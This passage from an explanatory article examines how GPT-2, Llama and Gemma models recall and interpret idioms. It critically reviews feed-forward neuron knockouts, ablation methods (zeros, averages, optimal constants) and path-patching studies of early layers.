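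However, both checks concern the middle and later layers. Before layer 15, the lens's top words for the Poland question were fragments such as "A" and "(", so Merullo and colleagues had nothing to test. Belrose and colleagues found that changes in what a lens decodes matched changes in the model's output better in later layers than in earlier ones, although the tuned lens did somewhat better than the raw lens throughout.

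For the early layers in the idiom study, the most relevant check is Haviv and colleagues' own experiment. Switching off early feed-forward neurons disrupted recall far more than switching off late ones. This result does not depend on the lens, but it answers a different question, because a layer can be necessary for recalling "milk" without being where "milk" rises in the ranking.

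## What happens when early feed-forward sublayers are switched off?

Haviv and colleagues tested which layers recall depends on by disabling feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 medium and checking whether the model could still complete idioms. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 1, each with 4,096 feed-forward neurons. The team randomly chose 100 of the 364 idioms the model completes correctly, and ran it on each with neurons disabled in one, two or three consecutive layers. They left the attention sublayers unchanged.

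### Ten neurons and the other 4,086

Removing a whole feed-forward sublayer would show whether the model needs it, but not whether it needs a few of the neurons or most of them. Haviv and colleagues divided each sublayer's neurons into two groups and disabled the groups in separate runs. For each idiom, they ranked the sub-updates in a layer by

|m| · ‖v‖

where m is the neuron's activation and ‖v‖ is the length of its output vector. The product is the length of the sub-update. A neuron with an activation of 2 and an output vector of length 3 therefore ranks above one with an activation of 5 and an output vector of length 1.

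In one condition, the team zeroed the activations of the ten highest-ranked neurons, whose sub-updates they call "dominant". In the other, they kept those ten and zeroed the remaining 4,086. The team reports that the ten make up 0.1% of a layer's sub-updates, but 10 out of 4,096 is 0.24%.

A 24-layer model has 24 single layers, 23 pairs of neighbouring layers and 22 runs of three, which makes 69 ranges. Each range had two conditions, so every idiom was tested with 138 different knockouts.

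The ten neurons can differ from idiom to idiom. *knockouts.py*, the script the team released for this experiment, reads each idiom's ranking from a saved file, presumably from a run of the intact model. This matters slightly when the range covers several layers, because disabling neurons in layer 2 changes the input to layer 3, and the ten neurons that the script disables in layer 3 may no longer be the ten largest there.

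A long sub-update doesn't necessarily favour the idiom's last word, "milk", because it could point in an unrelated direction. The choice of ten comes from a 2022 study by Geva and colleagues of how sub-updates change word probabilities. Using ordinary Wikipedia text and a 24-layer GPT-2, they examined the layer where the feed-forward sublayer moved the model's eventual prediction into first place, where it stayed. The ten largest sub-updates in that layer raised the word's score by an average of 1.3 each, compared with 0.01 for ten random ones. On average, the most favourable of the ten largest added 8.5 to the score and the least favourable subtracted 4.9.

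Each large sub-update therefore has far more influence than a typical one, but there are only ten of them. If 0.01 is typical of the layer, all 4,096 sub-updates together add about 41 to the word's score, and the ten largest supply only 13 of that, so thousands of small sub-updates can together outweigh the ten large ones. The estimate is rough because 0.01 is a rounded figure, and the total could be anywhere from 20 to 60. It also leaves out rival words, whose scores may have risen as well.

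### An invented example

Suppose that before a layer processes "crying over spilt", "milk" has a score of 1.0, "water" 1.5 and "wine" 1.2. One large sub-update in the layer adds 0.4 to the score of "milk", and forty small ones add 0.05 each. None of these sub-updates changes the scores of the other two words. These numbers are made up, and the percentages below are calculated as if the vocabulary contained only these three words.

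| Sub-updates kept | "milk" | "water" | "wine" | Top word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 3.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | "milk" (79%) |
| The forty small ones | 3.0 | 1.5 | 1.2 | "milk" (72%) |
| The large one | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.2 | "water" (38%) |

Removing the forty small sub-updates changes the model's answer, but removing the large one does not, even though it is eight times the size of any other.

Now suppose that earlier layers had already raised "milk" to 2.0. With all its sub-updates, the layer brings "milk" to 4.4, or 91%. Without the forty small ones, "milk" reaches only 2.4, or 59%, but it still comes first. Removing the forty neurons no longer changes the predicted word, even though they contribute as much as before. The number of changed predictions therefore depends on how far ahead the word already is, as well as on what the disabled neurons do.

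The example uses the scores immediately after the layer. In the real experiment, the knockout also changes what the later layers compute before the model gives its answer.

### The effect in each part of the network

The first layer had by far the largest effect. When Haviv and colleagues disabled its 4,086 smaller sub-updates, the model changed its prediction for all 100 idioms. This result makes it very likely that the true rate for this model's memorised idioms is above 97%. Disabling only the ten largest sub-updates also severely disrupted predictions in this layer, but not in others. In both conditions, the correct word dropped from first place to an average rank beyond 6,000.

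That average doesn't show how many idioms the ten largest sub-updates affected. The vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if twelve of the correct words fell to last place and the other 88 stayed in first, the average rank would still be about 6,000. The team says the first layer also stands out in this condition when they count changed predictions, so the damage probably affected more than twelve idioms.

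The effect is much smaller from layer 2 onwards. Disabling the smaller sub-updates of layers 2 to 4 (12,258 neurons) pushed the correct word down by 60 places on average. The model would then give the wrong answer, but a word at rank 60 is still in the top 0.2% of the vocabulary. The average could mean that the model kept much of its preference for the correct word in most cases, or that a few idioms failed badly and the rest were barely affected.

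The term "early layers" therefore covers two effects of very different size. Switching off any range that starts at layer 1 includes the damage from losing that layer, and switching off layers 2–4 instead of layers 1–3 reduces the loss from thousands of places to 60. Layers 2 to 10 also matter for recall, but far less than layer 1.

The share of predictions changed by knockouts fell steeply over the first ten layers and then more slowly. In layers 11 to 24, knockouts rarely changed the predicted word, but disabling sub-updates in just three of these layers lowered its probability by up to 33%. Haviv and colleagues write in their introduction that intervention in the upper layers does not affect recall, which is accurate only if recall means getting the top word right.

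For layers 1 to 9, they report that probability falls by up to 50%. This figure presumably leaves out layer 1, because a word ranked 6,000th has a probability of almost zero. They also don't state whether the percentages are percentage points or proportions of the original probability. A word that starts at 0.6 would drop to 0.27 if it lost 33 percentage points, but to 0.4 if it lost a third of its probability.

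### Do the results confirm the two phases?

Haviv and colleagues connect the steep part of the decline with candidate promotion and the flatter part with confidence boosting. On their account, the early sublayers move the right word to the top of the candidate ranking, so the model gets the word wrong without them, while disabling the later ones only lowers its confidence.

The results match this account's predictions and support it better than the rank curves do, because they don't rely on the logit lens. But other explanations also predict a similar decline.

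One is the lead the word has built up, as in the invented example. By layer 18, "milk" may be so far ahead that no three sublayers could overturn its lead, even if each contributes as much as an early one. The drop of up to 33% in probability shows that the later sublayers contribute substantially.

The number of later layers may also affect how much harm a knockout does. A knockout in layer 2 alters the input to 22 later layers, while one in layer 23 affects only one. Errors can grow as they pass through the network, so early knockouts might do more harm even if every sublayer did equally important work. Later layers can also repair damage, as Chen and colleagues saw when they added noise after the first layer, and this would make early knockouts less harmful. The knockouts measure only the combined effect of losing the sublayer's own work, error growth and repair.

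### Many neurons, or one small one?

Outside the first layer, the model could largely do without the ten largest sub-updates, so it is unlikely that an idiom usually depends on a few neurons with very large outputs in one of these layers. This is the main thing the experiment adds to a knockout of whole sublayers. Disabling 4,086 of 4,096 neurons is nearly the same as removing the sublayer, so that condition alone would have shown only that the model needs early sublayers.

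The experiment doesn't show that recall is spread over many neurons, though it may well be. For example, a single neuron in layer 3 could detect "crying over spilt" and promote "milk", with a sub-update that ranks 200th by length. Disabling the ten longest sub-updates would leave it untouched, while disabling all the others would remove it. The result would look the same as distributed recall, even though the phrase depended on one neuron.

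An experimenter could distinguish a single crucial neuron from distributed recall by splitting the 4,086 smaller sub-updates into a hundred random groups of about 41 and disabling one group at a time. If a single neuron were crucial, disabling its group would destroy the completion, and disabling any other group would have almost no effect. If recall were spread out, disabling any group would weaken the completion slightly.

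The team's own script, *knockouts.py*, could do part of this. Besides the top ten, it can disable the largest 1, 100 or 1,000 sub-updates in a layer, in ranges of up to five layers. It can also keep only the largest 100 or 1,000 and disable the rest. If the model still failed with the largest 1,000 in place, it would have to depend on some of the 3,096 smallest. The paper reports results only for the split at ten.

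The larger group also has about 409 times as many neurons as the smaller one, which could explain much of the contrast without any connection to idioms. Suppose that each small sub-update is a tenth as long as a large one and that they all point in random directions. A sum of n random vectors of equal length is about √n times as long as one of them. The ten large sub-updates would then add up to a vector about 3.2 times as long as one large sub-update, and the 4,086 small ones to a vector about 6.4 times as long. Disabling the small ones would disturb the residual stream about twice as much, even if none of them had anything to do with "milk". A fairer test would compare groups that make an equally large total contribution.

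Geva and colleagues, discussing their own method, raise the possibility that neurons have effects in combination that none of them has alone. Two sub-updates could each look irrelevant to "milk" when someone ranks the vocabulary by their output vectors, yet together put the stream into a state that a later layer turns into "milk". It would then be misleading to say that either neuron holds a share of the phrase.

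Other experiments have changed a model's predictions by altering very few neurons. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) describe *LM-Debugger*, a tool for inspecting GPT-2's sub-updates and switching them on or off. Given "My wife is working as a", the model's top words were "nurse", "teacher" and "waitress". After they switched on two neurons associated with software, out of roughly 98,000 in the network, the top words included "software", "programmer" and "developer". Switching a neuron on in this tool means setting its activation to match the largest in its layer, so this finding is consistent with the idiom result. A few neurons may be able to steer a prediction at such high activations even if the model doesn't normally depend on them.

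The idiom result is a reason for caution when using such tools to explain recall. LM-Debugger displays the ten most dominant sub-updates in each layer. A user studying "crying over spilt" would see mostly sub-updates that the model can do without, at least after the first layer.

### Are the largest sub-updates about the idiom at all?

The ten largest sub-updates might be dispensable because their effects are general and have little to do with the phrase. Geva and colleagues found that a small set of neurons, 1.7% of those in their 24-layer GPT-2, had the most extreme effects on the top-ranked word. Some of these neurons, spread across all the layers, promote common words such as "the". Others are in the upper layers and promote unlikely words, which seems to leave the order of the leading candidates unchanged.

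These neurons were active mostly when the input had no more than three tokens or when the next token was easy to guess, such as the full stop at the end of a sentence. Idiom prompts nearly fit this description. The dataset's idioms average 4.7 words, so the average prompt has fewer than four words, and "crying over spilt" has only three. The ten largest sub-updates for an idiom could therefore include several that would be just as large for any short text.

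Comparing the lists of ten neurons for different idioms would show whether the neurons are specific to one phrase, but Haviv and colleagues do not report how much the lists overlap. If the same neurons appeared for "crying over spilt" and "make a mountain out of a", they could hardly be specific to either. The comparison would be especially useful for the first layer, the only one where disabling ten neurons did serious damage.

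### What zeroing removes

Zeroing has a drawback in GPT-2 because of its activation function, GELU. For negative inputs, GELU returns a small negative number, never lower than about −0.17, whereas many activation functions return exactly zero. Its output approaches zero as the input becomes strongly negative. When nothing in the text is relevant to a neuron, the neuron will therefore often still add a small negative multiple of its output vector to the stream.

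With thousands of neurons in this state, the small amounts may add up to an offset that is much the same for every text, and the later layers were trained with that offset in place. Zeroing 4,086 neurons removes the offset, along with anything the neurons contribute to the idiom, whereas zeroing ten neurons leaves nearly all of the offset intact. This alone could explain some of the difference between the two conditions.

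A mean knockout would leave the constant offset in place. If the first layer's smaller sub-updates still proved essential, the model must depend on how they vary from text to text. Haviv and colleagues used only zeros, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of losing information about the phrase from the effect of losing an offset that every prediction relies on.

The words the model predicts after a knockout would also help to distinguish these cases. If it completes "crying over spilt" with "wine", it has lost the idiom but can still predict something that people spill. If it produces a comma or a random fragment, the knockout has damaged much more than memory. The paper reports the rank and probability of the correct word, but not what replaced it.

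### Which positions in the prompt?

An experimenter can disable a neuron at every position in the prompt or only at the last one, "spilt". Haviv and colleagues don't say in the paper which they did. Their script doesn't show it either, because it passes the prompt, a set of layers and a set of neurons to a separate helper function that disables the neurons.

The meaning of the results depends on whether the sublayer outputs are set to zero only at "spilt" or at every word. If only at "spilt", the vectors for "crying" and "over" stay intact, and later attention sublayers can still bring information from them. Any damage to the prediction would then show that the model needs early feed-forward processing at the position where it makes the prediction. If the outputs are zeroed everywhere, the knockout also disrupts the processing of each earlier word. The model might then fail because it can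 no longer recognise "crying", which it must do before it can recognise the phrase.

The saved file holds one ranked list of neurons per layer for each idiom, with no separate lists for each token. If the list is for "spilt" and the zeros apply at every token, then the ten neurons the script disables at "crying" are not necessarily the ten largest there.

The script may also differ from the version used for the published figures. By default it samples 30 idioms instead of 100, though a user can change this with one setting. On the *IdioMem* page for the dataset and code, Haviv, Cohen and colleagues (2023) describe the release as work in progress.

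The team ran the knockouts on only one of the four models in their study, so the experiment does not show whether GPT-2 large or the two BERT models depend on their early feed-forward sublayers in the same way. They also disabled neurons only for memorised idioms, not for ordinary text or idioms that the model gets wrong. Without that comparison, we can't tell whether the first layer is essential for recalling a phrase in particular or for predicting any text.

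## Is the damage specific to memorised phrases?

When Haviv and colleagues switched off all but ten neurons in the first feed-forward sublayer of GPT-2 medium, the model failed on all 100 idioms they tested. Erasing the embedding table would have the same result, but that wouldn't show that the table stores idioms, because a model without embeddings can't predict anything. The model may depend on its first feed-forward sublayer in the same way. If ordinary predictions also fail without it, the model's failure to complete "crying over spilt" is very weak evidence that the sublayer stores memorised phrases.

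Most of the relevant studies count layers from 0, but Haviv and colleagues count from 1, so their layer 1 is layer 0 in those studies.

### Ordinary text without the first layer

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted layers one at a time from four GPT-2 models, including GPT-2 medium, and four Pythia models. They deleted a layer by setting the output of both its sublayers to zero, so the residual stream passed through unchanged. They then ran the damaged models on a million tokens from the Pile, a large and varied text collection, and compared the predictions with those of the intact models.

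Deleting layer 0 was catastrophic. The damaged models spread their probability thinly over many words rather than predicting the same word every time. Deleting a middle layer, or swapping it with its neighbour, did far less damage, generally leaving 72% to 95% of the model's accuracy intact. Belrose and colleagues had found a similar contrast in Pythia-6.9B.

The idiom experiment produced much the same pattern, with a collapse at the first layer and modest effects at later layers. At the first layer, the correct word fell to an average rank beyond 6,000, as one would expect from a model that spreads its probability over many words, so the result can be explained without appealing to memory.

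However, Lad and colleagues removed the attention and feed-forward sublayers together in this experiment. Studies of the 12-layer GPT-2 small provide evidence about the feed-forward sublayer alone. One standard task is completing sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with the right name. The names are interchangeable, so the model can't rely on a memorised phrase. Even so, *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that feed-forward sublayer 0 contributes substantially to this task, while no other feed-forward sublayer contributes much individually. *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing* (2023) tested whether the model distinguishes singular from plural, and damaging feed-forward sublayer 0 again caused the largest drop. In *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023), sublayers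 0 and 9 were the most important for continuing sequences such as "1 2 3", though a model may well have memorised some of those.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) measured the damage to predictions of ordinary text in an experimental architecture, where part of each feed-forward sublayer computes logical operations. Zeroing that part in layer 0 raised perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between, by about 187. The accompanying rise in loss implies a ninefold increase in perplexity, from the low 20s to about 210. Zeroing the same part of any one deeper layer raised it by only 1 to 6. The architecture is unusual, so the exact figures don't apply to GPT-2.

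### A second embedding

Lad and colleagues infer that the first layer works more like an extension of the embedding than like a normal layer. Pythia's architecture supports this. The attention and feed-forward sublayers in each Pythia layer run in parallel on the same input, so feed-forward sublayer 0 receives no information from other positions. Its output at "spilt" is the same in every sentence. It therefore can't detect the phrase "crying over spilt", and it can help predict an idiom only by providing a more useful representation of each word.

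GPT-2 runs the attention sublayer first, so its first feed-forward sublayer could in principle respond to a phrase. But *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one attention head in GPT-2 small, found that this sublayer largely takes over the role of the embedding. GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed words and to score its predictions, so the raw embedding of "spilt" will tend to favour "spilt" as the next word, which is rarely right. The model may therefore benefit from replacing the embedding early on.

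To test how much the later layers need the original embedding, the study subtracted it from the residual stream immediately after feed-forward sublayer 0 had added its output. The average loss on the first 1,024 tokens of 3,000 documents was 3.044, compared with 3.047 for the intact model. Since removing the embedding did not raise the average loss, the later layers must be able to get the identity of each word from what layer 0 adds. Deleting the output of feed-forward sublayer 0 may therefore stop the model from producing "milk" simply because the later layers can no longer tell that the words were "crying", "over" and "spilt".

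In *Half the Nonlinearity Is Wasted*, Balogh (2026) examined how complicated this early transformation is by replacing the feed-forward sublayer, one layer at a time, with the linear map that best reproduced its outputs. In GPT-2 large, replacing the layer 0 sublayer raised perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 1.77%.

This matters for the idea that the sublayer stores phrases, because a linear map can't produce an extra response only when "crying", "over" and "spilt" occur together. Its response to a mixture of signals is the sum of its responses to each signal, apart from a constant. GPT-2 large therefore needs very little phrase detection from its first feed-forward sublayer for ordinary text. But idioms are rare in Wikipedia articles, so a model could lose many of them with almost no change in average perplexity. Running the idiom test on the modified model would be more informative. If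 the model still completed "crying over spilt" with "milk", the first sublayer would not need to detect the phrase.

The same replacement in Pythia-2.8B raised perplexity by 513%. That increase can't be a sign of stored phrases, because feed-forward sublayer 0 in Pythia receives only one token at a time. It must be doing something complicated with individual tokens. The effect in GPT-2 medium, the model in the idiom experiment, is unclear. Balogh describes replacing the first layer as catastrophic in his introduction, but his list of layers tested in that model begins at layer 1.

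### Cutting the routes into a sublayer

In *When Does Routing Become Interpretable?*, Javadov (2026) left all the sublayers running and changed only their inputs. The results are therefore not another test of early feed-forward sublayers, although they look like one.

Javadov's main model has 28 layers and 600 million parameters. An ordinary transformer passes on a running total, but each sublayer in this model receives a weighted mixture of earlier states, including the original embedding. The model learns the weights during training. Javadov set the weight of one kind of source to zero and rescaled the others so that they still summed to one.

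He gave the model prompts that pair names with words at random, such as "Alice" with "river", and had it predict the word paired with one of the names. The random pairings leave no familiar phrase to recall. Cutting the route from the embedding to the feed-forward sublayers in the first nine layers lowered the log-probability of the correct answer by 6.38, which divides its probability by about 590. Cutting the route to the attention sublayers in those layers lowered the log-probability by only 0.14, and cutting the route to later feed-forward sublayers had almost no effect.

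Early feed-forward sublayers in this model therefore depend heavily on the original words even when the task involves no memorised phrase. This fits the idea of a second embedding, but it doesn't show what removing the sublayers' outputs would do. The result may also be specific to the architecture. Javadov ran the same test on a model trained in the ordinary way and then converted to this format, and cutting the embedding route made no difference. The converted model gave that route only about 4% of the weight, and its running total already contained the embedding.

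### Zeros, averages and the best constant

Zeroing may make the first sublayer look more important than it is. In *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, Li and Janson (2024) distinguish two ways in which replacing a component's output can harm a prediction. Deletion removes information the model needs, while what they call spoofing occurs when the replacement value itself gives the later layers misleading information.

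Suppose a model relies on a single component to distinguish two inputs. If the component's information disappears, the model can sensibly give each answer a probability of 50%. If the experimenter instead inserts the component's output for the wrong input, the model will confidently give the wrong answer. A replacement can also conflict with the rest of the residual stream and put the later layers in a state that never occurred in training. Zeroing is known to carry the same risk.

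Zeroing a component can damage performance on a task even if the component is irrelevant to it. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) explains that this is because relevant components in later layers read from the same residual stream. Replacing the component's output with its average keeps the input to those later components closer to normal.

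Li and Janson measured how much of the damage comes from the choice of replacement. They searched for the constant that does the least harm:

a* = argminₐ E[ℒ(M(X; a), M(X))]

M(X) is the intact model's prediction for an input X, M(X; a) is its prediction when the component's output is fixed at a, and ℒ measures the difference between them. E averages this difference over many inputs. The best constant, a*, zero and the average all contain no information about any particular input, so if zero does more damage than a*, the extra damage must come from spoofing.

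They applied this to all 144 attention heads and 12 feed-forward sublayers of GPT-2 small, using the task with the names. For the median component, replacing the output with the best constant did 11.1% as much damage as replacing it with zero and 33.0% as much as replacing it with the average. Spoofing therefore caused about 89% of the damage from zeroing and about 67% of the damage from averaging. Using the average reduces spoofing but leaves much of it. Most of these components are attention heads, so the figures may not hold for the first feed-forward sublayer.

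The choice between replacing activations with zeros and replacing them with averages also seems to matter more in GPT-2 than in most models. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) identified the 1% of units most relevant to each grammatical phenomenon it tested, then replaced their activations using both methods. The damage from the two methods had a correlation of 0.988 or more in most of the models, including Llama and Mistral, but 0.541 in GPT-2, the lowest of all. Average activations were close to zero in the highly correlated models but often differed significantly from zero in GPT-2. Haviv and colleagues used only zeros, in a GPT-2 model.

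Still, their result could hold under a different method. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) compared zeros, averages and outputs from other inputs as replacements for model components. When the experimenters replaced the components that a prediction depended on, the results for the three methods differed by only seven points. The choice of method mattered much more when they kept those components and replaced everything else. The prediction then stayed the same in 33% of cases with zeros and 3% with outputs from other inputs.

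Any replacement carries some risk. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) found that many kinds of intervention push a network into states outside its natural range. These states are sometimes harmless, but they can activate pathways the network does not normally use. A good precaution is to apply the same replacement to comparable text without an idiom and check whether the damage is smaller.

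### Idioms against plain paraphrases

*Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang et al., 2025) makes this comparison in Llama 3.2 1B, which has 16 layers. Oh and colleagues published the study at the EACL conference in March 2026.

They chose 245 idioms that people had rated as also making sense literally, such as "kick the bucket". They put each idiom into a sentence that breaks off before giving a reason, for example "He would kick the bucket because he was so". If the model continues with "old" or "sick", it is probably processing the idiom as "die". If it continues with "angry" or "mad", it is probably processing the phrase literally. Some sentences ended in "too", "a" or "the" instead of "so".

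A larger model, Llama 3.3 70B, wrote two paraphrases of each sentence. Here they were "He would die because he was so" and "He would kick the container because he was so". The team compared the scores that the larger model gave to every possible next token after each paraphrase. The 20 tokens that most favoured the first paraphrase became the figurative candidates, and the 20 that most favoured the second became the literal ones. The figurative score of a sentence s is the total probability that Llama 3.2 1B gives to the figurative candidates:

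F(s) = Σ p(c | s), summed over the 20 figurative candidates c

The literal score L(s) is the same sum for the literal candidates. If a knockout changes F by −0.30, the total probability of the figurative candidates has fallen by 30 percentage points.

The candidate lists vary in quality. For "bend over backwards", the literal list includes "flexible" and "stiff" and the figurative list includes "grateful" and "eager", which all seem reasonable. For "up the creek", the figurative list includes "new", "long" and "small", which have no obvious connection with being in trouble. Poor candidates probably make real differences harder to detect, and they also make the size of a change for any one idiom harder to interpret.

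The knockout replaced a sublayer's output at the idiom's tokens with its average output over all the idiom sentences. The words after the idiom were processed normally.

Knocking out feed-forward sublayer 0, 1 or 2 substantially lowered the figurative score, while the literal score rose. The changes in the two scores differed significantly in layers 0 to 3. From layer 4 onwards, knockouts had almost no effect, so what later feed-forward sublayers add at the idiom's own tokens hardly matters. Those sublayers could still contribute at the final position, where the model makes its prediction, because the team did not alter that position.

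The rise in the literal score matters because general damage should lower the probability of both sets of candidates. The model shifted towards words like "angry", as though the sentence described someone kicking a container. It had lost some of the figurative meaning but could still use the individual words.

### Layer 0 and layer 1

The team then applied the knockouts to the paraphrases, measuring the figurative score for "He would die" and the literal score for "He would kick the container". At layer 0, the feed-forward knockout badly damaged the idioms and both kinds of paraphrase. At layer 1, it damaged the paraphrases significantly less than the idioms.

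The layer 0 result supports the objection to the 2022 experiment. It also shows that the first sublayer's general importance is not merely a product of zeroing, since Oh and colleagues used averages instead. The layer 1 result is evidence against the objection, because the damage to idioms is greater than the damage to ordinary phrases.

If GPT-2 medium works similarly, the most informative part of the 2022 experiment is the part that left the first layer intact, although its effects were much smaller. This comparison is rough because the layers of different models don't correspond exactly.

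The paraphrases control for some differences. "Kick the container" has the same number of words and the same grammar as "kick the bucket", so neither length nor grammar can explain the difference in that example. But "kick the bucket" is also a much more familiar sequence of words. Layer 1 might be equally important for "brush your teeth", which is familiar but literal. The experiment doesn't show whether the difference comes from figurative meaning or from familiarity, though either would be interesting for the question of memory.

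There is also evidence that layer 1 has more general functions. In a GPT-2 experiment on grammar in *Uncovering Intermediate Variables in Transformers using Circuit Probing*, the largest drops came from feed-forward sublayers 0 and 1. Removing random parts of the network did less damage in layer 1, so the effect there was more selective, but the task did not involve idioms. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) reports that twelve models join word fragments into words in a layer it calls Layer 1. If its numbering starts at 0, this could be the layer where idioms stood out, and the model might use related processes to combine fragments into words and words into phrases.

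Knocking out attention in layers 0 to 3 also lowered the figurative score and raised the literal one. The contrast was greatest at layer 1, where the figurative score fell by 0.30 and the literal score rose by 0.16. Attention knockouts in layers 0 to 2 affected the paraphrases less than the idioms. Idioms therefore depend on early attention as well as early feed-forward sublayers.

The team repeated the knockouts in Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 0.5B and Qwen2.5 7B. As before, early layers were important for the figurative reading, and idioms differed from the unambiguous paraphrases. The result is therefore unlikely to be peculiar to one small model.

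### When the context settles the meaning

Oh and colleagues also placed a sentence before the idiom to indicate which reading was correct. "His breath rattled after every step" suggests the person is dying, while "The vending machine ate his coins" suggests he is about to kick something. They kept only the cases where the model responded to the context in the right direction.

When the context was figurative, knocking out an early feed-forward sublayer lowered the figurative score by up to 0.62 and raised the literal score by up to 0.66, so the context alone was not enough to keep the figurative reading. When the context was literal, knocking out feed-forward sublayer 1 still lowered the figurative score by up to 0.33, so the early layers had evidently promoted the figurative meaning somewhat even where it was wrong.

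Attention in layers 3 to 7 then seems to help correct this. When the team knocked it out after a literal context, the figurative score rose and the literal score fell. They also changed which context the idiom's tokens could attend to. The interpretation shifted mainly in layers 2 to 6, although a figurative context already had an effect at layer 0.

### Heads, patching and competing routes

The team knocked out each attention head separately at the idiom's tokens to find which ones were involved. They selected the 20 heads whose removal ranked highest both for lowering the figurative score and for raising the literal one. Eight are in layer 0, six in layer 1, four in layers 2 and 3 combined, and only two in later layers.

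To test whether these components were sufficient, the team ran the model on the literal paraphrase, "He would kick the container because he was so", and replaced the activations of the selected heads and the early feed-forward sublayers with those from the idiom sentence, which used "kick the bucket".

| Components copied | Change in figurative score (SD) | Change in literal score (SD) |
|---|---|---|
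| Selected heads and early feed-forward sublayers | +0.17 (0.49) | −0.29 (0.58) |
| Random components | −0.008 (0.09) | −0.005 (0.11) |

On average, copying these activations introduced the figurative meaning, and the difference from the random components was significant. But the effect varied widely between idioms. The figurative score rose by an average of 0.17, with a standard deviation of 0.49. Since no score can rise by more than 1, a spread that large means the score fell for some idioms.

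The team copied the activity of the heads and the feed-forward sublayers together, so the test can't show whether the effect came from the heads alone, the feed-forward sublayers alone, or the two in combination. The copied activity also contains information about the word "bucket", especially in layer 0. The patch might work by passing the word's identity to the later layers, while recognition of the idiom happens elsewhere.

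The random components are also a fairly weak control. Of the 20 random heads the paper lists, only four are in layers 0 to 3 and none is in layer 0. If these were the heads used in the control test, most were in layers where activity at the idiom's tokens had little influence anyway. Random heads from the first few layers would make a stricter control.

Further patching suggests that the two meanings reach the prediction by partly separate routes. The figurative meaning travels largely through the word "because", which comes straight after the idiom. Replacing the activity at "because" with activity from the figurative paraphrase raised the figurative score by up to 0.17, with the effect concentrated in layers 4 to 10. The literal meaning depends more on a direct route from the idiom's own tokens to the end of the sentence. Removing the literal meaning from this route lowered the literal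 score by up to 0.25, while removing the figurative meaning lowered the figurative score by only 0.10. Both readings therefore remain available after the early layers have promoted one of them.

### Meaning and the missing word

Oh and colleagues present their findings as consistent with those of Haviv and colleagues, and both studies find that idioms depend on early layers. But the studies measure different abilities. In the newer study, the model receives the complete idiom, including "bucket", and is scored on whether it can use the figurative meaning a few words later. In the 2022 study, the model has to supply the idiom's missing last word.

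A model's ability to interpret an idiom can differ from its ability to complete it, as Kim and colleagues found in tests of GPT-4o. An early sublayer could help a model interpret "kick the bucket" without helping it produce "bucket" after "kick the". The layer 1 result therefore can't replace the control missing from the completion experiment.

A direct test would repeat the 2022 knockouts with averages, on both idioms and predictable ordinary sentences such as "She unlocked the front door with her". If knocking out layer 1 removed "milk" but left "key" in first place, the damage would be specific to the memorised phrase in the 2022 study's sense.

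## How do attention and feed-forward sublayers turn separate words into a known phrase?

Oh and colleagues found that knocking out either early attention or early feed-forward sublayers impaired the figurative reading of idioms, which suggests that the two work together. A feed-forward sublayer processes only one position at a time, so it relies on attention to bring in information from earlier words.

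In the usual account, early attention sublayers gather information about a phrase's earlier words at the position of its last word. A feed-forward sublayer then detects the combination of words and writes a representation of the whole phrase into the residual stream, where later layers can use it.

A neuron could detect the combination if, for example, its input weights add one point for each of the three words and a constant bias subtracts 2.5. If the activation function turns negative numbers into zero, the neuron's activation is 0.5 when all three words are present and zero when any is missing. The neuron's output vector might raise the score of "milk" directly, or it might only mark the phrase as familiar so that a later layer can produce "milk".

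Attention could also help recognise the phrase. The weight an attention head gives to "crying" depends on how well a query vector computed at "spilt" matches a key vector computed at "crying". If the two match unusually well, the head brings more information from "crying" to "spilt" than it does between most other pairs of words.

### Idioms in Gemma 2 2B

Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, traced how information moves between the words of eight English idioms in Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers (numbered from 0). Each idiom had a paraphrase and several versions with one word changed. For "That was a piece of cake", the paraphrase was "That was easy", and one of the changed versions was "That was a slice of cake". The new word had to keep the grammar and most of the literal meaning but break the idiom.

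Gomes measured how closely the model's vector x at the last token of a sentence lined up with the vector y at the last token of the paraphrase, in the same layer:

cos θ = (x · y) / (‖x‖ ‖y‖)

A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction. By layer 4, "a piece of cake" had reached about 0.6, while the altered versions stayed below about 0.45. In later layers, the values for the idiom and its altered versions rose together. The gap at layer 4 is more informative than the 0.6, because a language model's vectors tend to point in similar directions whatever the text.

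To find the components behind the gap, Gomes used path patching, which replaces individual connections between components instead of a component's whole output. While the model processed the idiom, Gomes replaced one connection at a time with its value from an altered version. If this changed the similarity to the paraphrase by more than a small threshold, Gomes kept the connection as part of the idiom's circuit.

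Nearly all the exchange of information between words happened in layers 0 to 2, but "a piece of cake" did not score clearly higher than its altered versions until layer 3. Gomes concludes that the figurative meaning emerges in layers 3 to 5. Patching one attention head in layer 2 lowered the similarity by 0.09 to 0.20 for six of the eight idioms. No head after layer 2 had an effect above 0.03.

This head was selective about which words it connected. The match between "boat" and "missed" scored 70, but this fell to about 30 when Gomes replaced either word with a related one, and "boat" scored 18 or less with the verbs of three other idioms. The head was less selective with "kicked", which matched "buckets" and "pail" nearly as well as "bucket". Still, it seems to do more than copy earlier words forward. Its input has already passed through two layers, and Gomes found that in some cases this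 earlier processing made the last word attend more strongly to the rest of the idiom. The model may therefore alternate between gathering words and recognising phrases over several layers.

The method leaves out feed-forward computation by design, so it supports the account only indirectly. If the meaning emerges after attention has mostly stopped moving information between the idiom's words, then processing at the last word's position must produce it, and feed-forward sublayers are the obvious candidate. However, Gomes also excluded attention from the last word to itself and to tokens before the idiom, so these kinds of attention could contribute too.

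As in the study by Oh and colleagues, the model read complete idioms. Almost all the processing took place at the last word. Gomes suggests that preparing for "cake" at "piece of" would be wasteful because another word might follow. The circuits therefore can't show how a model recognises "crying over spilt" before it reads "milk".

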